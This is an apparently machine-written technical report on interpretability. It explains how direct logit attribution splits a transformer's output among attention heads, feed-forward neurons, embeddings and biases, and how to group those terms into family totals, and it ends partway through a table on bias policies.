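# Adding up component attributions in transformers: totals for attention, feed-forward, normalisation and residual terms

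## Background: how a transformer builds its output

The transformer is a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. To explain why a model gave a particular output, researchers often divide that output among the model's many parts and give each part a score. This is called component attribution. A model of ordinary size yields so many scores that people then add them up into a few groups, such as one total for attention and another for the feed-forward layers. The meaning of these totals depends on how the model builds its output.

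### One token's path through the model

A decoder-only language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, using only the tokens up to and including that position. For example, at the last position of the prompt "Paris is in", a good model gives a high probability to "France".

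The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "in" becomes the starting vector at that position. Its length is hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This length stays the same from the first layer to the last. GPT-2 and some other older models also add a second vector at this step to encode the position.

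The layers come next, and there are often several dozen of them. A standard layer has two sublayers, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The description of both below is close to the one in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

An attention block contains a number of heads that run in parallel. For the position "in", a head computes a query vector from the vector there, and a key vector from the vector at every position up to and including "in". The dot product of the query with each key gives one number per position. The head scales these numbers and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. It then computes a value vector at each position, takes their average under those weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which brings it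 back to full length. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Attention is the only place in the model where information passes from one position to another. Whatever the vector at "in" comes to contain about Paris, some head must have brought it there.

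Textbooks usually describe joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products gives the same answer. Every per-head score depends on this equivalence, because it gives each head its own output vector that can be recorded.

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Many papers call it a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Most current models use a version called SwiGLU, in which a third matrix produces a second set of numbers and the block multiplies the two sets entry by entry before multiplying by the second matrix (described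 in Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation*). Both versions produce one vector per position, so the difference hardly matters here.

Neither block replaces the vector it received. Each one adds its output to it:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

(The notation doesn't show that attention also takes in the vectors at earlier positions.) After any number of layers, then, the vector at "in" is the embedding plus the output of every sublayer so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no computing of its own and later sublayers have no other access to what earlier ones produced. Researchers therefore say that a sublayer "reads from" the stream when it takes the current vector as input, and "writes to"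 it when it adds its output.

Transformers also use normalisation throughout the network. It rescales a vector to keep its size within bounds, which makes training more stable. One version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square rather than the standard deviation.

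In the *pre-norm* layout, which *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes as the default in modern language models, each sublayer normalises only its own input. The update is $x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$, so the running sum $x$ carries forward unchanged. The original transformer used the *post-norm* layout, $\text{Norm}(x + F(x))$, which normalises after the addition, so every sublayer rescales everything that earlier sublayers added.

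A pre-norm model applies a final normalisation to the finished stream. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, gives a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. The logit for "France", for example, is the dot product of the normalised vector with the "France" column. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

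The probabilities that the softmax produces depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the level of a single logit has no meaning by itself. If the logit of "France" exceeds that of "Italy" by 2, the model gives "France" about 7.4 times the probability of "Italy", whatever the other logits are. Many studies therefore explain a logit difference, the score of one candidate token minus the score of another.

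### Three questions that one score may answer

An attribution score measures how much some part of the computation contributed to an output. Some methods assign these scores to the tokens of the prompt, but this report covers scores assigned to *components*, which are parts of the network whose outputs can be recorded separately, such as an attention head, a feed-forward layer or the embedding. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, under which every component's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream. A *component term* is the number credited to one component for one output quantity on one input. The same head gets a different term if the prompt changes, or if the output quantity is for "Germany" instead of "Italy".

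But "how much did it contribute" is ambiguous. In an invented example of a familiar kind, an early feed-forward layer writes something that amounts to "in France" into the stream at the position of "Paris". Many layers later, an attention head at the position "in" attends back to "Paris" and copies this content over, and the copied vector raises the logit of "France". The increase could be credited to the feed-forward layer, which wrote the content, or to the head, which copied it to the position where it affected the output.

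One question is what each component wrote to the output. The unembedding acts on a sum of vectors, so once we account for the final normalisation, each vector adds its own amount to the logit. *Direct logit attribution* credits each component with the amount it adds. The late head gets credit under this method, but the early layer gets none for what it wrote at "Paris", because the logit at "in" is computed from the stream at "in". Jantsch and colleagues make the same point about embeddings, which do not contribute directly to the logits at later positions.

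If the question is instead where the content came from, the credit belongs largely to the early layer, because the late head only passed that content on. There are two broad ways to trace the source. The first, used by Chen and colleagues, is to calculate backwards, splitting the head's term among the earlier components whose outputs it drew on, then splitting those terms again, until all the credit has reached the embeddings. The second is an experiment in which a researcher runs the model on "Rome is in", records what the early layer wrote at "Rome", puts that vector in the corresponding place in the run on "Paris is in", and checks whether the answer moves towards "Italy". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, call such a transplant a handoff. They distinguish direct accounting, which credits the last component that wrote a piece of the answer, from handoffs, which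 credit its source.

Finally, a researcher may want to know what would change without the component. They replace its output with something uninformative, recompute everything after it, and compare the new logits with the old. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements: a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, its output on another prompt, or its output on a noisy version of the same prompt. The choice matters because a vector unlike those the later layers normally receive may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the component's role. In the story, removing either component might lower the logit of "France", but it might also have little effect if a second head copies the same content or later layers compensate for the loss.

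These quantities are different and need not agree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a component can contribute a great deal by their method, which works from a single recorded run, and still be causally unnecessary.

The residual stream at any layer is the plain sum of what came before, but subtracting a component's vector from that sum does not reliably show what the model would output without the component. If the stream changes at layer 10, every sublayer from layer 11 on receives a different input, and because of the nonlinear functions, the normalisation and attention to other positions, each of them may write something different. The old list of outputs no longer describes the new run. Elhage and colleagues' description of the stream as having a "deeply linear structure" can obscure this. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, raises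 this objection while granting that the stream is a sum. It also argues that a network without any residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, with a weight of one on the last layer's output and zero on all the others, so the property by itself is of little use.

This seems right as a warning about interventions. It is a weaker objection to dividing up what the components wrote in a single run, because that requires only that the vectors add, and they do. However the component terms are grouped, their sum does not show what would happen if a component were removed.

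### From many terms to a few totals

Gao and Gao study, among other models, Qwen3-4B, which is small by present standards. It has 36 layers with 32 query heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. Adding the 36 feed-forward layers and the embedding gives 1,189 component terms for one logit at one position of one prompt. A finer breakdown can give each neuron its own term, or split each head's term by the positions the head attends to.

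Few questions need 1,189 separate numbers as an answer. People usually want to know whether the model got its answer mainly by moving information around or mainly by processing it in place, which roughly corresponds to comparing attention with feed-forward. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small transformers trained on a problem about elliptic curves, compares the attention heads as a group with the feed-forward layers for this sort of reason. Other questions need other groupings. Gao and Gao add up terms within bands of neighbouring layers to show how deep in the network the answer takes shape. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the heads' terms by source token and adds them up over stretches of the prompt to compare the influence of different pieces of text.

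Grouping by type is the case that matters here. A *family* is a set of components of one type: attention, feed-forward, normalisation, embedding or bias. A *family total* is the sum of the component terms in one family, with their signs, so that a head that pushes against "France" lowers the attention total. Here is a made-up case, a model with two layers and two heads per layer, where the quantity to explain is a logit difference of 2.4 between "France" and "Italy":

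| Family | Component terms | Family total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +0.1, −0.4, +1.9, +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Feed-forward | −0.5, +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Embedding | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Bias | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| All | | +2.4 |

A grouping of this kind can be read as a division of the output only if every term is in exactly one family and the family totals add up to the quantity being explained. The totals can add up to that quantity only if the component terms do, a property known as *completeness*.

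A list of components can easily count some terms twice or leave others out. Double counting happens when the list mixes levels, for example by including both an attention block's output and the outputs of its heads, or both the state of the stream at some layer and the components that built it. Terms get left out when they seem too minor to write down. The summed formula in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* covers the attention and feed-forward outputs but omits the embedding. This doesn't affect the note's argument, but family totals built on the formula would fall short by the embedding's share, which is 0.3 in the table. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies* includes the embedding but states that it ignores normalisation. The real model does normalise, so the terms add up to the logits of a slightly different model. Elhage and colleagues also ignore normalisation, along with biases,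 to keep their exposition cleaner.

The requirements also leave many choices open. An attention block in an older model may contain a learned bias, a constant vector that it adds to the stream regardless of the prompt. One person may count that vector under attention, because the attention block adds it, and another under bias, because no head computes it from the text. Either way, each term belongs to one category and the totals add up to 2.4, but the two attention totals differ.

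## From one logit to a list of component terms

The component terms in the earlier table were made up. Direct logit attribution is the simplest way to compute real ones. It requires one run of the model, a record of each component's output, and some arithmetic.

### Deriving the terms

Take a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, and look at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. The finished stream there is

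$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ is the output of attention head $i$ (counting the heads of all layers) and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $l$.

The final RMSNorm divides $x$ by its root mean square, $\rho = \text{rms}(x)$, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Write $\gamma$ for the vector of gains, $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and $u_y$ for the unembedding column of token $y$. The logit of $y$ is then

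$$\text{logit}(y) = u_y \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot x}{\rho} = \frac{(\gamma \odot u_y)\cdot x}{\rho}.$$

The second form attaches the gain to the unembedding column instead of the stream, which gives the same number. Subtracting the logit of a second token $y'$ leaves a single direction to compare the stream with:

$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \frac{w \cdot x}{\rho}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'}).$$

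The dot product of $w$ with a sum of vectors is the sum of the separate dot products, so

$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \frac{w \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_i \frac{w \cdot a_i}{\rho} + \sum_l \frac{w \cdot m_l}{\rho}.$$

Each piece on the right is a component term. The sum is exact, because $\rho$ is the number the model divided by in this run. But $\rho$ depends on every component, so treating it as a constant (frozen normalisation) leaves each component's effect on the divisor out of its term.

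We can work through an example by hand using a model with vectors of length two, one attention block, one feed-forward block and all gains equal to 1. Let $w = (2, -1)$ be the direction for "France" minus "Italy". The final residual stream vector is $(3, 4)$, and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.536$.

| Component | Vector | Dot product with $w$ | Component term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | +0.566 |
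| Attention | (2, 1) | 3 | +0.849 |
| Feed-forward | (0, 3) | −3 | −0.849 |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 2 | +0.566 |

The logit for "France" is 0.566 higher than the logit for "Italy", which makes "France" about 1.76 times as probable. The attention and feed-forward contributions to this difference cancel exactly, so you can't tell from the difference alone that either contributed.

In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) splits a head's influence on the logits into a direct part, which these terms measure, and an indirect part, which passes through later computation. The list already includes the indirect part, in the terms for the later components that wrote it, so crediting it to the head as well would count it twice.

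### Where the method comes from

In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", which applies a model's output step to vectors inside the model, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. nostalgebraist took the vector after each of the 48 layers in the largest version of GPT-2, converted it to logits as if it came from the last layer, and looked at the top tokens. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, and the prediction was often close to its final form well before the last layer. But sometimes the prediction settled late. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model arrived at the second "plasma" only in the last few layers.

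The logit lens applies the output step to the whole residual stream at successive depths. Nostalgebraist notes that this shows what the model "believes" after each step, but not how the step changed that belief. Finding the component terms requires applying the output step to each addition separately. Nostalgebraist began to do this for the attention and feed-forward blocks in a notebook added to the logit lens post in May 2021.

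In December of that year, Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra. They started from a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. With one attention layer, multiplying everything out gives the same product plus one expression per head. Each expression corresponds to a path from the prompt's tokens to the logits, and the logits are the sum of what the paths contribute. The path that skips all the heads is the embedding's term. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Deeper attention-only models have a path for every chain of heads, and direct logit attribution amounts to grouping the paths by their last head.

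*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) writes out the sum for models with feed-forward layers and applies it to pairs of competing tokens. For example, after "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than its logit for "have". The paper's equation multiplies the last state of the stream by the unembedding column, without the divisor $\rho$ that a model with a final normalisation needs.

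*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open language models, and attributed part of the problem to layers that represent the same feature in different ways. Component terms only partly share this problem. They divide up a logit the model actually produced, and the division is correct whether or not an intermediate state of the residual stream makes sense as a prediction. But the terms of early components may be hard to interpret. An early layer may write its vector in a form that only later layers can use, and the dot product of that vector with $w$ may then be small, or large by accident. The dot product is still exactly what the vector added to the logit difference, but we can learn little from it about the layer's function.

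### Why one logit is a poor target

The same derivation works for a single logit, with $w = \gamma \odot u_y$, but the result is easy to misread. If a component writes a vector that raises every logit in the vocabulary by 5, its term for "France" is +5, possibly the largest in the model, even though the component doesn't change any probabilities.

The sign of a component's contribution to a single logit can also mislead. In the small example, let the unembedding columns be $(3, 1)$ for "France" and $(1, 2)$ for "Italy", which gives the difference $(2, -1)$ used above. The feed-forward vector $(0, 3)$ then adds 0.849 to the "France" logit and 1.697 to the "Italy" logit. An explanation of the "France" logit alone would list the feed-forward block as supporting "France", although it shifts the logit difference towards "Italy" by 0.849.

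A logit difference removes uniform shifts, because whatever a component adds to both tokens cancels, but someone has to choose the second token. A component that raises "France" and "Italy" by similar amounts, say by detecting that the answer is a country, gets a term near zero, even though it may be the reason that neither "the" nor "love" has the highest logit. The prompts in Gao and Gao's experiments have two candidate labels, which settles the choice, but open-ended text usually has no natural second token.

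The alternative is to centre the logit by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The direction becomes $w = \gamma \odot (u_y - \bar{u})$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the unembedding columns. A uniform shift again contributes nothing, but the component that recognises countries now does contribute. However, the average counts every token equally, including tens of thousands that had no real chance of appearing. A component can therefore have a positive term because it lowers the logits of those tokens, with almost no effect on the probability of "France". So a logit difference is better when there is an obvious rival, and a centred logit is better otherwise.

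### Computing the terms with TransformerLens

Many researchers do this arithmetic with TransformerLens, a Python library that records a model's internal vectors as the model runs. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) contains the code that lists, scales and scores the components.

The library can list the components at several levels of detail. One function returns the token embedding, the position embedding if the model has one, and the attention and feed-forward outputs layer by layer. Another splits attention into heads. A third gives the fullest breakdown, with every head, every feed-forward neuron (or, optionally, every feed-forward layer), the embeddings and a single row for accumulated biases. Each function returns a stack of vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream, and a list of labels in the same order.

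The library then normalises the stack by dividing every vector by the same number, the divisor it recorded at the final normalisation. (If the model uses LayerNorm, the library first subtracts from each vector the mean of that vector's entries. Centring the parts and then adding them gives the same result as centring the sum.) The vectors must share a divisor for the terms to add up to the correct total. If each vector in the small example were divided by its own root mean square, the three terms would be 2.83, 1.90 and −1.41, which add up to 3.31 instead of 0.566. The library offers this separate normalisation as an option for the logit lens, where each vector is a whole state of the stream rather than one of its parts.

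Finally, the library takes the dot product of each scaled vector with the unembedding column of the chosen token or, if the user names a second token, with the difference between the two columns. This step doesn't multiply by the gain $\gamma$, so the terms are correct only if the unembedding matrix already includes it. The loading option `fold_ln` folds the gain into that matrix. If the user turns this option off, the library computes terms for a different direction from the one the model used.

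The worked example in the code's documentation contains another kind of mistake. It looks for the component that does most to make a very small model finish "Why did the chicken cross the" with "road". With the embeddings and attention layers listed, there are ten components at seven positions, or seventy numbers. The example finds the largest of the seventy and uses its index in the flattened list to look up a name among the ten labels. It prints the attention output of layer 3. But the first seven numbers in the flattened list all belong to the token embedding, one for each position, so the largest number is actually the embedding's score at the sixth position. That score is irrelevant to "road", which the model predicts at the seventh. Selecting the last position before looking for the largest term would avoid the mistake.

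### Checking that the terms add up

Errors like a missing gain are easy to catch because the correct total is known. It helps to check the list in two stages. The first compares the sum of the unscaled vectors with the final stream recorded from the model. A mismatch here means the list omits a component or contains one twice. A common mistake is to list the heads but omit the attention block's output bias. If the vectors add up, the second stage compares the sum of the scaled terms with the logit difference in the model's output. A mismatch here points to the wrong position, the wrong divisor, an unfolded gain or a bias in the output step.

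The check can't detect errors if one of the terms was calculated by subtraction. TransformerLens has an option that adds a final row to the list of heads, equal to the stream minus the sum of the head outputs. With that row included, the vectors always add up to the stream, even if the head outputs are wrong.

Passing a valid check shows that the accounting is correct, but not that the terms explain the model's behaviour. Gao and Gao call their own accounting an identity that does not test faithfulness.

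### An example: who writes the label?

Gao and Gao, for example, studied three base models of a few billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and report the direct accounting for the first two on 144 prompts. Each prompt lists short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, often a nonsense word. Complaints might be labelled "bar" and compliments "foo". The last sentence has no label, and the model has to supply it. Gao and Gao decompose the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For labels of one token, this equals the logit difference, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum.

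The sum of the component terms differed from the model's own margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3. (A nat is one unit of log-probability, equivalent here to one unit of logit.) The paper's introduction describes this as agreement to within 0.05 nats on each prompt, but an average can't support a claim about every prompt. Rounding is a likely cause of the gap. The models ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart, and subtracting two such numbers can be expected to produce errors of a few hundredths. These errors are small compared with the margin, but not compared with the contribution of a single head, which is at most 0.2 nats in Qwen.

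For prompts with twelve labelled sentences, the average margin in Qwen was +0.68. Gao and Gao replaced the final sentence with one from the other class, which made the other label correct. The margin for the original label fell by 1.33, to about −0.65. The table shows how much each total contributed to the original margin and how much it changed. The fourth row is calculated by subtraction, so it also includes rounding and any closing error.

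| Part of Qwen3-4B | Contribution to the margin | Change after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Whole margin | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Nearly all of the original margin comes from attention in the last six layers. After the swap, the two attention bands together change by −1.48, more than the margin itself, and the late feed-forward layers offset part of this change. Gao and Gao interpret those feed-forward layers as a prior towards the label that the model has seen most often. This is hard to reconcile with the prompts, because the twelve examples contain each label six times, and a fixed preference for one label should not shift by 0.25 when only the final sentence changes. The results better support the narrower claim that these layers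 counteract the change.

The contributions are spread over many heads. Gao and Gao derive an upper limit on what one head can write, which depends on how much the head attends to the labels, how much its output differs between the two labels, and the length of $w$ relative to $\rho$. With no head above 0.2 nats, a swing of 1.33 takes at least four heads, even if each goes from contributing the full 0.2 for the old label to the full 0.2 against it. In Qwen, 14 of the 1,152 heads account for half of the swing and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 of the 576 heads account for half and 45 for 80%.

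Attention in layers 21–29 matters more than its direct contribution in the table, which is −0.36 of the −1.33. When Gao and Gao transplanted the attention outputs of those layers from the swapped prompt into the original run, the margin moved by −1.10. These layers contain the heads that look up the label whose examples match the final sentence and bring it to the last position. Heads in layers 30–35 and late feed-forward layers then turn much of that information into logits, so the direct credit goes to those later components.

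Large direct terms did not predict the effect of removal very well either. Gao and Gao expected from the sizes of the terms that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers would lower the +0.68 margin by 0.3 to 0.5. When they replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts, the margin fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They count this as weak support. The interval is wide enough to be compatible with both the prediction and no effect.

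## Which terms count as attention and which as feed-forward

Most terms are easy to classify, since a head's term counts as attention and a feed-forward block's term counts as feed-forward. The harder cases are learned constants, parts that only scale other outputs, and newer kinds of layer that fit neither family well. Most of these cases can be settled by assigning a term to the family of the part that adds the vector to the residual stream, and counting anything that only scales that vector towards the same term.

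### Attention by head and by source token

Leaving biases aside for now, an attention block's output at the last position $i$ is the sum of its heads' outputs,

$$\text{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j W^h_O,$$

where $v^h_j$ is head $h$'s value vector at position $j$, $a^h_{ij}$ is its attention weight on that position, and $W^h_O$ is its slice of the output matrix. Taking the dot product with $w$ and dividing by $\rho$, as before, gives one number for each head and source position:

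$$t^h_j = \frac{a^h_{ij}\,(v^h_j W^h_O)\cdot w}{\rho}.$$

Adding these numbers over positions gives the head's term. Adding them over heads shows how much the block drew from one position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* does this for stretches of the prompt. Adding them over both heads and positions gives the block's term.

The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) multiplies the output direction by each head's slice of the output matrix once, which gives a short vector in the head's own space. It then compares that vector with every recorded value vector. This takes less computation because it avoids building a full-length vector for every pair of head and position.

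*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each head further into "attention neurons", one for each dimension of the head's value vector. A layer with 16 heads of 128 dimensions each has 2,048 attention neurons. None of these divisions changes the attention total, because they all split the same vector.

A source-token score credits everything that earlier components wrote at a position, not just the word there.

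### What the missing query-key term hides

Queries and keys determine the attention weights, but they add nothing to the residual stream, so they have no term. Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on "Paris", whose value vector would add 2.0 to the logit difference at full weight, and weight 0.1 on "is", whose value vector would add nothing. The head's term is 1.8. With equal weights it would be 1.0. The extra 0.8 comes from the match between query and key, but it is attributed to the head and to "Paris". Even if an earlier feed-forward block wrote the content that produced the match, the 0.8 still counts toward the attention total.

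For some prompts, treating the attention weights as constants leaves out the most interesting part of the computation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give several examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their earlier method held the weights constant and traced influence between "features", directions in the model's internal vectors that a separately trained network picks out. In a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the method found a strong direct link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally". This link is correct but doesn't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than some other word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method likewise linked the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model had selected 1945.

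Another example from Kamath and colleagues shows that splitting attention output by source token can credit the wrong word. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour word back to "banana" when the colour fits, and a different set does so when it doesn't. Splitting either set's output by source token credits "banana" and not the colour, because the colour acts through the queries. But when they suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

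Their remedy is to split the attention score. Once the normalisation is frozen, the query and the key are both linear in the residual stream, so their dot product expands into a sum with one term for each pair of query-side and key-side features, plus bias and error terms. For the heads that retrieve "Sally", the important pairs involve a search for any name and a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

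These pair scores can't be added to the family totals because they sum to an attention score, not a logit. The softmax then turns that score into a weight that also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between positions. Chen and colleagues keep everything in logit units by passing each head's credit back through its queries, keys and values in equal thirds, but the equal split is a convention. It seems better to report query-key scores in a separate table, next to the heads they concern.

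### Feed-forward blocks by neuron

The output of a feed-forward block is also a weighted sum of vectors. As Ferrando and colleagues write it,

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, o_u,$$

where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $o_u$ is its output vector, a row of the block's second matrix. The neuron's term is $n_u\,(o_u \cdot w)/\rho$. In models that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it, that scaling goes into the term as well.

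Chen and colleagues point out that attention and feed-forward blocks both apply a set of weights to a set of vectors. Attention computes its value vectors from the residual stream, while a neuron's output vector is a fixed parameter. This difference is the mathematical basis for the rough description of attention as moving information and feed-forward as processing it in place.

Plain and gated blocks differ only in how they compute the activation:

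$$n_u = g(x \cdot k_u) \quad \text{(plain)}, \qquad n_u = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot p_u) \quad \text{(gated)}.$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU or GELU, and $k_u$, $g_u$ and $p_u$ are learned input vectors. Swish multiplies a number by its sigmoid. The gate has no term of its own, for the same reason that queries and keys have none.

In a feed-forward block without gating, activations are never negative with ReLU and only slightly negative with GELU, so each neuron pushes a given logit difference almost entirely in one direction. A gated neuron can have a large activation of either sign, so the same output vector may favour "France" on one prompt and "Italy" on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

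Adding up all of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward block leaves no error, but adding up only the most active ones does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the error in the block's output exceeded the output's own variance. With a trained linear correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, which are trained replacements for feed-forward blocks built from more readable features. The error in the block's output was still larger than with transcoders. Attributions that use either substitute need a separate term for the error it leaves.

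### Experts and routers

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a large set of smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and selects a few. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the layer's output as

$$y = \sum_i g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the router's weight, which is zero for every expert not selected. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, write it as one more weighted term in the sum.

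All expert outputs count as feed-forward. The router's weight multiplies the expert's output, so it is included in that expert's term, or in each neuron's term if the expert is split into neurons. Without the weight, the terms would not add up to the correct total. An expert with a router weight of 0.2, for example, would be counted at five times what it added. The router itself adds no vector and gets no term, so the sum doesn't show why it chose an expert, just as the sum doesn't explain an attention pattern because the query-key computation has no term.

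Selection by the router doesn't guarantee a large term. Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert may output a vector near zero, so they measure its activity by the length of its weighted output instead of by the router's weight alone. They also tested whether descriptions of experts in OLMoE, an open model, matched what the experts did. For each of 30 experts, they wrote prompts on which the description implied that the expert would promote a certain word, then ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution to that word. The described expert usually came first or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects only eight of the layer's 64 experts for each token, and the other 56 have terms of exactly zero. Any selected expert with a positive term is therefore in the top eight, so only first place is strong evidence. Herbst and colleagues call this test causal attribution, although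 it involves no intervention.

Li and colleagues report feed-forward and attention totals for six older models on factual questions. They add up increases in log-probability rather than logit terms, so their totals need not sum to the model's output but still allow a rough comparison. The last column is the ratio of the two totals.

| Model | Type | Feed-forward | Attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
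| Llama-7B | Dense | 5.16 | 4.03 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 1.5-7B | Dense | 6.49 | 4.14 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 6.74 | 2.96 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Experts | 7.36 | 3.18 | 2.3 |
| OLMoE | Experts | 4.98 | 4.40 | 1.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Experts | 6.79 | 3.03 | 2.2 |

The table doesn't show that dense models are generally more balanced than mixture-of-experts models, although Li and colleagues contrast Qwen 1.5-MoE's heavy reliance on its experts with a more even balance in dense models. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has the most even balance of the six, and the dense model Mistral has almost the same totals as Mixtral, which has experts.

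In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward total can be split into a part from the shared experts and a part from the routed experts, but neither part measures how well those experts would perform alone. Li and colleagues found that Qwen 1.5-MoE had the correct answer among its top ten tokens 85% of the time with its usual experts, 3% with only the shared expert, 0% with only the top routed expert, and 82% with those two together.

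### Three policies for biases

Older models such as GPT-2 have learned biases in both attention and feed-forward blocks, though Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave them out. Query and key biases don't need to be assigned to either total, because they affect only the attention weights. The same is true of a feed-forward block's input bias, which affects only its neurons' activations. Each block's output bias is a fixed vector that the block adds to the residual stream, so it counts towards that block's total.

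The value bias looks as if it should depend on the attention pattern, because the head adds it to every value vector before taking the weighted average. It doesn't, because the weights sum to one:

$$\sum_{j} a^h_{ij}\,(v^h_j + b^h_V)\,W^h_O = \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j W^h_O + b^h_V W^h_O.$$

The head adds the same vector $b^h_V W^h_O$ wherever it attends. Splitting the head's output by source token while leaving the bias in the value vectors divides this constant among the prompt's tokens in proportion to their attention weights. A token can then receive credit just because the head attended to it.

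There are three ways to handle biases. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) counts them with their sublayers, since its direct logit attribution treats the whole output of each attention or feed-forward block, including biases, as a component. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) give biases their own terms, each with an activation fixed at one. They split the input to a neuron rather than a logit, but the biases are counted in the same way. TransformerLens also gives biases a separate row, and the four-family split of BERT makes them one of the families. Chen and colleagues leave biases out, arguing that constants carry no information about the input.

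The choice can change a family total by much more than the bias total. In the made-up example with a logit difference of 2.4, the biases contributed −0.1, which could consist of −0.6 from attention and +0.5 from feed-forward.

| Policy | Attention | Feed-forward | Embedding | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
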